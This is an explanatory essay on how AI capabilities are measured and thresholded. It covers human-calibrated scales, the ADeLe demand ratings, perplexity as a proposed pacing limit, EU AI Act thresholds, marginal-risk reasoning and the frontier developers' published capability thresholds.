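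The reason is that the groups had taken different tests. Most of the average humans' scores came from common-sense questions, which are easy for people but used to be hard for AI models. The formula rated these questions as difficult because models had failed them, and so gave people a lot of credit for answering them. The skilled generalists had mostly taken difficult science tests. On GPQA Diamond they scored 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. That score is low partly because the questions were selected for being ones that most non-experts got wrong.

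The Policy Lab thinks more data would probably fix the order. Most human groups had only two to four scores each, and one of the skilled generalists' scores came from a single computer science student. When the Policy Lab filled some gaps with estimated scores, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human, though the average human still ranked too high. More data would help, but the formula would still assume that all test-takers find the same items hard. A person who can solve a doctoral chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a simple question about where an object is, but this often hasn't been true of AI models. Dropping the benchmarks that don't fit the assumption restores the expected order, but it also restricts the scale to technical and scientific tasks, so the scale's name then needs to specify that class of tasks.

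A reader objected that models clearly haven't passed domain experts, since experts still have jobs. The Policy Lab replied that its result concerns accuracy on closed-ended test questions, and that real experts took those tests under time limits and did worse than leading models. Both points are reasonable, but they are about different things, which is easy to miss when an axis called "capability" has the label "domain expert" on it.

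### Measuring what tasks demand

The ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* starts from the tasks and doesn't use other models to calibrate the scale. Its designers were dissatisfied with average scores. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. That average doesn't show how likely the model is to solve a particular problem, even if we know whether the problem is easy or hard, and it is a poor guide to the model's results on other mathematics benchmarks.

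ADeLe rates each item on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover branches of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual the item is and its volume, meaning how much work it contains. A question with ten simple sums is harder to get entirely right than a question with one, but it doesn't require more mathematical skill, so ADeLe counts the extra difficulty as volume.

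For each scale, a written rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with three example tasks for each level. For example, a story might require the reader to realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, although Anne has moved it. That story might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applies the rubrics, and the researchers checked that its ratings agreed with people's. They used it to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks.

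To get a model's profile, testers run it on the rated items and plot its success rate against the level of each demand. The success rate usually falls as the demand rises, and the model's ability on that demand is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. The profile is a list of 18 numbers that doesn't depend on any other model's results.

In the designers' example with four abilities, a model with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 is given an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the item demands level 4 of the second ability and the model has only level 2. Someone comparing only the averages would expect it to succeed, since the model's average ability is 2.25 and the item's average demand is 1.25.

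The ratings can also show what a benchmark measures. In the ADeLe Team's analysis of 14 benchmarks, nine did not properly measure any of the abilities their designers claimed, either because they lacked items at enough levels or because their items also demanded other things.

To test ADeLe's predictions, the researchers trained a separate program for each of 15 language models to predict from an item's ratings whether the model would solve it. They measured accuracy by how often the program gave a higher chance of success to an item the model solved than to one it failed. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. On new items from familiar tasks, the scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.88. On tasks the program hadn't seen, which is a much harder test, they fell modestly, to between 0.73 and 0.85.

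These are good results for predicting individual answers, but they don't show that the 18 ability levels alone are enough, because the program also learned from each model's past successes and failures. The models were also much weaker than today's. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that far more powerful models and agents have appeared since version 1.0, which dates from March 2025.

ADeLe's results don't depend on a population of models, but its levels are still based on people's descriptions of what makes tasks demanding, and a rubric doesn't guarantee that the step from level 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. Romero and colleagues tried to give the levels a common unit by estimating what share of the world's population would succeed at each, which made the scale depend on a reference class again, this time of people.

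### Are the steps equal?

On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between values represent equal differences in the quantity measured. Claims about the speed of AI progress need such a scale. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. If the index only ranks the models, this finding doesn't show how fast ability grew.

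Test results alone can't show that the steps are equal. Take the Rasch formula and define A as e^θ and D as e^b. The chance of success is then A / (A + D), which gives exactly the same predictions as before:

| Model | Ability as θ | Ability as A |
|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | 2.7 |
| second | 2 | 7.4 |
| third | 3 | 20.1 |

On the first scale, the models are equally far apart. On the second, the gap between the second and third models is 2.7 times as large as the gap between the first and second. No set of right and wrong answers could be evidence for one scale over the other. METR's time horizons relate to the Epoch index in roughly the same way. The logarithm of the horizon follows the index fairly closely, so the same models can appear on a nearly straight line in a chart of the index and on a steep exponential in a chart of the horizon.

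Time horizons are measured in hours, but each additional hour may not represent the same amount of ability. METR measured horizons of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to those hours, this one update would have been a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes.

The apparent acceleration in 2024 could also come from the tests. Epoch notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, and that METR's time horizons also grew faster that year. But 2024 also brought many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which may separate reasoning models more sharply than older benchmarks did. METR's suite also combines very short software tasks with longer ones that require many steps. Both charts could therefore bend at about the same time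 without confirming each other. The slopes in Epoch's formula are meant to correct for differences in how sharply benchmarks separate models, but they do so only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve.

One reply from defenders of these scales is that equal steps on a Rasch scale have a meaning, because each step multiplies the odds of success on any suitable item by the same number. This is true, but it makes the scale a measure of success on those items. Tripling the odds of answering mathematics questions correctly isn't obviously the same as becoming three times as good at mathematics.

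A better reply is that many uses don't require equal steps. A developer that must add security to any model above 150 only needs to know whether a model is above 150. ADeLe's predictions about particular tasks would be just as accurate if someone stretched part of the scale. So the objection is serious for claims such as "progress has doubled in speed" or "twice as capable", but much less serious for rankings and thresholds.

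The history of temperature also gives some hope. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water disagree slightly in between, because the two liquids expand differently. For a long time nobody could tell which thermometer's degrees were equal in size. Thermodynamics later defined temperature without relying on any particular liquid. Perhaps a theory of intelligence will do the same for AI. At present, AI measures disagree much more than thermometers did, since some show steady growth and others show exponential growth. They also have no fixed points like those of water.

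The comparison with temperature also suggests a test for whether a scale has eliminated its reference class. People used water to calibrate the Celsius scale, but a room's temperature reading doesn't change when somebody discovers a new liquid. If an AI model's score changes because other developers release new models, the score still depends on a reference class through the scale's calibration. On this test, ADeLe and an index with fixed benchmark difficulties do better than an index refitted every few months.

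A score can pass the test and still be uninformative. Most people know what 30 °C feels like, but an index score of 174 means little to someone who doesn't know what models at 150 can do. Readers need examples of what models at other scores can do to judge whether 174 is high, though those examples don't have to be part of the score.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using a different kind of scale to limit AI development. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki wants the measure to inform shared safety standards.

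A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 25% would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower loss means better predictions. The published figures are for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

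GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the correct token from about 37% to 47%.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on the same text, taken from its own code and kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. The interval problem applies here too, because the same drop in loss may not bring the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale.

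In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published a week after Pachocki's post, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the shared measure and call it the "closest approximation of model IQ". They don't say where the first limit should be or who would check that developers obey it.

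Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The post published Anthropic's own losses and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan objects to using loss as the basis for a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable because it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to do things such as write code and solve science problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports two further objections from the same post. A limit on loss would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning for progress, which has alignment problems of its own, and developers could spend the time under the limit finding better ways to train models.

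OpenAI's models support the first objection. Lorica points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also differed little in loss. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss would probably have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

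Developers could also game the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, and −ln(0) is infinite, so a single Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones, such as training on data that makes a model worse at predicting the test text.

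Comparing losses between developers is also difficult, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 100-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 20. If one divides the passage into 20 tokens and the other into 25, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Dividing by the number of characters would give 0.2 for both, but the comparison would still require testing both models on the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic used different texts and units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that readers can therefore compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

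Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily create a shared test text. They support the proposal despite its faults because they think AI development should slow down now and a flawed limit could be improved later. They think neglecting reinforcement learning makes the limit incomplete but not harmful. They worry more that developers would keep discovering better training methods without using them, then catch up quickly once the limit was relaxed or broken. Pachocki's proposal partly allows for this incompleteness, since it would base the limits on perplexity "and other measurements".

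The harder problem for Altman and Brockman's version is that they want to limit AI "relative to people", and a loss of 0.7 doesn't refer to people. Giving people the same prediction test wouldn't help much, because people are poor at guessing the next token. Language models far weaker than today's already beat them at it, so by this measure AI passed human ability years ago. To find the loss at which AI is too far above human ability, somebody would have to choose a group of people and a set of other tasks, compare models at various losses with those people, and repeat the comparison whenever reinforcement learning improved what a model with a given loss could do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

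## Should a threshold follow the most advanced models?

Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, whereas European law compares AI models with one another. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model with "high-impact capabilities" counts as posing systemic risk. Its provider, usually the developer, must then do more, such as testing the model for dangers, reducing them and reporting serious incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

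The EU AI Act's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in "the most advanced" general-purpose models.

### Who are the most advanced?

"Match or exceed" is less vague than "highly capable" because it makes a comparison, but "the most advanced" is still vague. Suppose five models score 95, 93, 90, 82 and 70 on an agreed test. If "the most advanced" means the single best model, only one of the five has high-impact capabilities. If it means the top three, a score of 90 is enough. Every model in the top group matches at least itself, so somebody has to decide where the group ends before the definition can be applied. The definition also doesn't specify how to classify a model that matches the leader in mathematics but falls short of a different leader in writing.

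Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the Act may cover models they never release to the public. If such models also count among the most advanced, the word "recorded" raises a further problem, because a company may have to compare its model with systems it has never been able to test.

The European Commission's interpretive *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, did not settle the question. According to a law firm's commentary, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission has deliberately kept the standard of "the most advanced models" broad because it expects the standard to evolve.

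### A fixed number for a moving class

The Act does contain one definite number. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb estimates the total for a language model as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore reach the line after about 17 trillion tokens:

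6 × (1.0 × 10¹¹) × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁵

Computation is a convenient stand-in for capability because developers can estimate it before a model exists to be tested. But it creates only a presumption, and a provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's commentary, notes that the burden of proof is on the provider. Technology's Legal Edge explains that showing safeguards have reduced the risk isn't enough, because the presumption is about what the model can do. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

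A fixed threshold covers a different class of models over time. As chips become cheaper and developers spend more, ordinary models pass 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold includes models far behind the leaders. Meanwhile, better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so the threshold can miss a model as able as some that it covers. Recital 111 lists both algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as reasons to adjust the number, but they can call for opposite changes. A regulator who wants to keep covering the same level of ability should lower the threshold as methods improve, whereas one who wants to cover only the leaders will probably have to raise it as training runs grow.

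*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models different lines would catch up to 2028. With any fixed line, the number of models above it grows at an accelerating rate. The study also considers lines that follow the largest model at the time of each release:

| A model counts if its training computation is at least | Models caught each year (median forecast) |
|---|---|
| about a third of the largest model's | about 7 |
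| a tenth | about 15 |
| about 3% | 21 to 22 |

These numbers stay roughly stable from year to year, though the uncertainty around them is wide. A regulator with enough staff to examine 15 models a year could plan around the second threshold, but not for long around a fixed one.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended many parts of the Act but not the definition or the 10²⁵ presumption. The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, without new legislation. In 2025, the news service MLex reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the computation threshold among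 the year's priorities but lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The Commission doesn't appear to have updated it since.

### A formula with a reference model

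A regulator could instead test directly whether a model matches the leaders. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) describe a method in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that doesn't represent the Commission's position. The regulator would choose a reference model on the border of the class, and any model that scored at least as high on a set of benchmarks would count as having high-impact capabilities.

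As a demonstration, they used 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 (the hardest problems from a mathematics collection) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). For each benchmark, they subtracted the average score and divided by the spread. They then used principal component analysis, as Krakauer did, to combine the four results into one. In terms of the original scores, with 70% written as 0.70, the result is:

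Score = 2.60 P + 3.27 G + 2.30 M + 1.98 H − 5.25

Here P is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, M on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval. The last term sets the average of the 33 models to zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight only because the models' scores on it varied least. When the weights are adjusted for spread, the four benchmarks count almost equally.

GPT-4o, the reference model in the demonstration, scores 0.99. An invented model with results of 0.70, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90 is above that line:

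1.820 + 1.635 + 1.380 + 1.782 − 5.25 ≈ 1.37

Now suppose the regulator replaces GPT-4o with a stronger reference model:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (old reference) | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.99 |
| invented model | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.37 |
| invented new reference | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 2.09 |

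The line moves to 2.09 and the invented model falls below it, although its answers would be exactly the same as before. Two real models in the demonstration, Gemini 1.5 Flash (1.34) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (2.10), are in almost the same position. Nine of the 33 models, including Flash, count as having high-impact capabilities when GPT-4o is the reference, but only four do when Gemini 1.5 Pro is the reference.

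The formula ranks the models, but the choice of reference model determines which ones belong to the class. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the regulator, on legal, policy and risk grounds. They call their choice of GPT-4o arbitrary and say that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. They want the threshold to fall between the least capable of the most advanced models and the most capable of the others, which requires sorting the models into those two groups first.

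They recommend updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. To save money, they suggest, testers could exclude weak models early. In their illustration, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro wouldn't need the other tests. Developers might make a model score badly on purpose to avoid the rules, but they expect concern for the developer's reputation to discourage this, since customers read the same benchmarks. If the regulator gets a much higher score by the same method, they want that score to take precedence over the developer's.

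### How steady is the line?

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested whether the ranking depends on details of the data. Removing any one of the four benchmarks reversed the order of about 4% of model pairs. Adding random errors to the scores, typically of 2.5 percentage points, reversed fewer than 2%. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, but call the tests preliminary.

The classification of a model near the threshold is less stable, however. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o's 0.99. About three more correct answers on the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond would have closed the gap. Random errors of 2.5 points on all four benchmarks, the smallest in the robustness test, would typically shift a model's total by about 0.13, more than twice the gap. Such errors could easily have changed Mistral Large's legal position while hardly affecting the ranking. A regulator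 could deal with this by repeating the tests for any model close to the threshold.

The proposal lists other limits. The method measures only the abilities its benchmarks cover, and the four in the demonstration don't cover biology laboratory skills, for example. Nobody has fully shown what the combined score means, and it accounts for only 69% of the variation between the models. The demonstration also has known errors, such as DeepSeek-R1 ranking third from last because it kept running out of space before answering.

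The benchmarks are now dated as well. Hobbhahn and colleagues already suspected in May 2025 that HumanEval no longer separated the leading models, and o3-mini, released that January, had solved 97% of it and 95% of MATH-level-5. A perfect result on all four benchmarks gives a score of 4.90, so no model can score higher. Once ordinary models come close to 4.90, the formula can't separate them from the most advanced ones. The six-monthly updates are supposed to prevent this by replacing old benchmarks, and the full proposal adds tests of agents. But a new set of benchmarks needs new weights, and scores from different sets aren't directly comparable.

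### Should old models leave the class?

A regulator has good reason to look most closely at the newest and strongest models. If a model can do something that no earlier model could, nobody has yet seen how people will misuse it or whether existing defences work. Models that have been in public use for a year have at least some record. Testers are also scarce, and a threshold that covers hundreds of ordinary models could leave them less time for the few with new abilities. Older abilities may also become less dangerous as society adapts. For example, the ability to find a certain type of software flaw is less dangerous once most companies have fixed those flaws.

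On the other hand, a model doesn't become less dangerous when a stronger one appears. If the invented model above could help somebody plan an attack when the line was at 0.99, it can give the same help when the line is at 2.09. The danger could even grow, because older models often become cheaper and reach more people. As with Klein's blocks, the label "most advanced" may have been correct at the earlier date and incorrect at the later one, but losing the label doesn't make the model less useful to an attacker.

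A threshold that follows the most advanced models can also flag harmless ones. GPT-2 was among the most advanced language models of 2019, and it had trouble keeping a story consistent for a page. If every leading model were that weak, some would still meet the threshold because they matched the most advanced. Meeting the threshold is therefore a sign of danger only while the leading models are dangerous.

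Developers have a practical objection to a moving threshold because it makes planning harder. A company that starts a year-long project can work out whether the project will use 10²⁵ operations, but it can't know which rivals will release a stronger model before it finishes. Bertuzzi presents the threshold as a test of how well the EU can combine adaptability with legal predictability.

The arguments on the two sides mostly concern different decisions. A moving class is a sensible way to decide which models to examine first, but a poor way to decide when a developer may stop protecting people from a model it has already released. A regulator could use a moving class to select new models for scrutiny, and still require evidence about an old model's own risks before lifting the developer's duties. The Act has a procedure that could work like this. *Recital 111* allows a provider whose model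 the Commission has designated to request a reassessment of whether the model still presents systemic risks. The result would depend on whether the Commission considered the model's dangers or only its rank.

### Marginal risk

Several companies face a similar problem when they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. They consider marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. How large that risk is depends on what they count as already available.

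Suppose the yearly chance of some serious cyberattack was 1% before AI, is 3% with the models now on the market, and would be 3.2% after one more release. The new model would add 0.2 percentage points to the risk from AI already available, bringing the total increase since before AI to 2.2 points.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the thresholds that companies have published for cyberattacks. Amazon's critical threshold requires "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" for a moderately skilled attacker. If those tools include other AI models, a rival's release could bring an unchanged Amazon model back under the threshold. Meta's scenarios include breaking into a well-protected company for much less than criminals charge on the black market. That baseline would also move if AI made criminal services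 cheaper, and a model would then have to make the attack cheaper still to meet the threshold.

The main objection to such baselines is that they can make growing risk look normal. Suppose a developer tolerates up to 0.5 percentage points of added risk per release, and each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten releases that each add 0.2 points would all pass, but together they would raise the chance of an attack from 3% to 5%.

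Someone who measures marginal risk can accept this arithmetic and still defend the method, because a developer controls only its own release. If a free model already gives attackers the same help, withholding a second one protects hardly anybody and deprives other users of its benefits. On this view, a separate limit on total risk should address accumulation, since no single release causes it.

The reply is convincing when a release adds no risk and the older model will remain available. It is weaker when each release adds a little, and companies can rarely enforce a limit on total risk. It also depends on what "already available" means. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one whose weights people have downloaded. Two developers with equally dangerous models could also each justify a release by pointing to the other's plans, although the world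 would be safer if neither released its model. Jackson and colleagues want a threshold to mark the point where risk goes from tolerable to intolerable, which requires estimating total risk as well as the risk a release adds. Another option is to compare every release with what people could do at a fixed date.

### When a rival releases first

Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the company could lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm that the release had happened, judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's.

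The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic promised that, in that case, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

The public announcement is the most useful of OpenAI's conditions, because outsiders can check whether it has happened. The promise to stay more protective than the rival is weak by itself, because almost any safeguards would satisfy it if the rival had none. The clause therefore depends heavily on the judgement about overall risk, and the word "meaningfully" allows the small steps described above. Without such a clause, though, a careful developer might bear the full burden of its safeguards while attackers used the other model. The clause is most defensible when OpenAI can show that attackers are doing so.

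### Comparison with a model already judged safe

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) also compares new models with existing ones, but it uses a safe model as the reference. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models and was directing providers to the Code as a practical way to comply.

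A developer that has signed the Code may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if three conditions hold. The new model must not create materially different ways for the harm to occur. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also know of no other difference, such as in tools or safeguards, that would be likely to raise the risk. The developer can then skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code would otherwise require for that risk.

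The reference model must either have completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. These conditions stop a rival's reckless release from lowering the standard, which could happen if developers were free to compare their models with any available model. The exception for older models is less reassuring, because an earlier release date doesn't show that anyone assessed a model thoroughly.

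The comparison also fails on benchmarks that are now saturated, such as HumanEval, where a much stronger model may score no higher than the reference. The developer would then have to rely on its own knowledge of how the models differ, when an outside evaluator would be most helpful.

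## Can a threshold be set by what a system enables?

Using a reference model that has passed a safety assessment, or the "most advanced" models in the EU's definition, means comparing AI models with one another. A developer can avoid this by asking what a system would enable somebody to do. A four-metre ladder is short for a fire brigade's ladder, but it is tall enough for a burglar to reach a first-floor window. On this view, a capability threshold should depend on whether a system is capable enough to help somebody do a particular thing, regardless of how it ranks among other systems.

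A threshold can be defined by a harm, such as being "capable enough to help a novice make a weapon". If a system meets that threshold, a rival's new release doesn't change the fact. Naming the task also avoids the problem with Klein's "clever", because nobody has to decide how to weigh mathematics against writing. Three leading developers now write many of their thresholds roughly this way. Their wording mostly avoids comparison with rival models, but it still depends on other reference classes, such as novices, engineers and the tools of a particular year.

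### What "enough" means

Meier (2003), in *The Meaning of Too, Enough, and So... That*, treats "enough" and "too" as comparisons between two amounts. *Syntactic autonomy and result clauses* illustrates this with Meier's example "Bertha is old enough to drive a car". The first amount is Bertha's age. The second comes from a hidden conditional, roughly "if Bertha is this old, she can drive a car". The lowest age that makes the conditional true is the standard, and Bertha is old enough if she has reached it. Applied to an AI model, this gives:

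"the model is capable enough to do X" is true if and only if capability(model) ≥ the lowest capability at which a model could do X

"Too" marks the upper end of a range, while "enough" marks the lower end. In an example from Erlewine (2024), Fred has to be at least 18 and no more than 70 to drive, so he is old enough from 18 and too old only after 70. In AI policy the two words often go together. A model that is capable enough to help an attacker may be too capable to release without safeguards, but not too capable to release with them. A company can therefore announce that a model has crossed a threshold and still release it with safeguards, without contradicting itself.

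Most of the difficulty comes from conditions that the threshold leaves unstated. "Can drive" may mean that Bertha is legally allowed to drive or that she is physically able to, and the minimum age differs between the two. Similarly, how capable a model must be to help an attacker depends on who the attacker is, what tools they already have and how well defended the target is. A change in any of these can make the same model capable enough when it wasn't before.

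An "enough" claim can also be about an ability or something that has happened. "Bertha is old enough to drive" doesn't imply that she drives, but *Enough, too, and causal dependence (2018)* points out that "Mary was clever enough to leave early yesterday" implies that she left early. Some developers' thresholds likewise require only that a model could do something, while others require that it has already had some effect.

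### The thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out thresholds and the safety measures required at each. The wording below comes from version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

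| Threshold | Action | User | Baseline | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | give "meaningful" help that enables people to create known threats | novices with a basic relevant technical background | unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | 2021 |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | have the impact of giving every researcher a "highly performant" mid-career research engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's researchers | the same researchers in 2024 | 2024 |
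| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | nobody, or someone who only states a goal | none | none |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | stand in for a world-leading specialist | a well-resourced team | the same team with, for example, the best AI models of 2023 | 2023 |
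| Anthropic, AI research, first route | replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost | Anthropic | those employees | none |
| Anthropic, AI research, second route | double the rate of AI progress | not specified | the rate without significant help from AI | none |
| Google DeepMind, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | give help that adds to expected harm at a severe scale | actors with low to medium resources | a world without generative AI | none |
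| Google DeepMind, AI research, acceleration | have already been used to speed up AI progress substantially | not specified | historical rates | none |
| Google DeepMind, AI research, automation | do all the work of any Google team that improves AI | Google | that team, at roughly comparable cost | none |

The table supports the main claim of the "enough" view because none of these thresholds requires a model to match or beat its current rivals. One baseline includes AI models, but they are the best ones of 2023, so that class is fixed.

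Anthropic has repeatedly had to explain what it means by faster progress. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". When it published version 3.1 in April, Anthropic (2026) explained that this phrase could be read to mean either that AI doubled the rate at which AI capabilities improve or that it doubled researchers' productivity. Anthropic meant the first, which is harder to reach if doubling researchers' productivity doesn't double the rate of progress.

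Under version 3.4, which doesn't mention 2018 or 2024, progress must instead be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models. Neither rate may include significant contributions from AI. Automated research must also plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their computation and the efficiency of their methods each year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

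The July revision also settled how to treat AI tools that only offset a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of AI progress, but AI tools have kept it at the old rate. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without the tools. Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed, because it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement and progress hasn't accelerated. This choice also makes measurement easier, since the actual rate of progress is easier to observe than the rate there would have been without the tools.

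### Novices, engineers and hardened systems

The three companies define "novice" differently. OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background. For weapons of known types, Anthropic gives an undergraduate STEM degree as an example of a basic technical background. Google DeepMind describes its actors by their resources and doesn't mention education. A well-funded beginner and a graduate with no money could be classified differently under these definitions.

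The choice of reference class could decide whether a model reaches the threshold. Suppose testers use a harmless laboratory task as a stand-in for a dangerous one, and a model raises the success rate from 1% to 3% among school-leavers with some chemistry and from 5% to 20% among chemistry graduates. If "meaningful" help means a rise of at least 10 percentage points, the model has crossed the threshold for graduates but not for school-leavers.

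These novices play a different role from the bar exam candidates whom GPT-4 outscored. The threshold depends on whether a novice with the model can do something that a novice without it can't, not on whether the model is better than a novice. The class of novices still affects the standard, because it is part of the circumstances in the hidden conditional.

The mid-career research engineer is the more familiar kind of yardstick, because OpenAI measures the model's effect by what such a person would add. "Highly performant" is also a positive form with an intensifier. It presumably means highly performant for a mid-career engineer, so even within an "enough" claim it raises the usual questions about norms and borderline cases. "Meaningful", "substantially" and "severe" raise the same questions.

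The wording about Google's researchers is ambiguous. "Can fully automate the work of any team" could mean that the model can replace whichever team one picks, or that it can replace at least one team. The first reading is more natural and much more demanding, since some teams' work is presumably far easier to automate than others'. Anthropic avoids this ambiguity by requiring a replacement for its "entire set" of research scientists and engineers.

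Both companies include costs in their thresholds, so a model could cross either one without becoming more capable. If a research staff costs $100 million a year and a model could do all its work for $600 million, the model is outside Anthropic's factor of five. If cheaper computation cut the model's cost to $500 million, it would be inside. Including costs makes sense for a threshold about AI's effect on the pace of research, because a company is unlikely to replace its staff with something six times as expensive.

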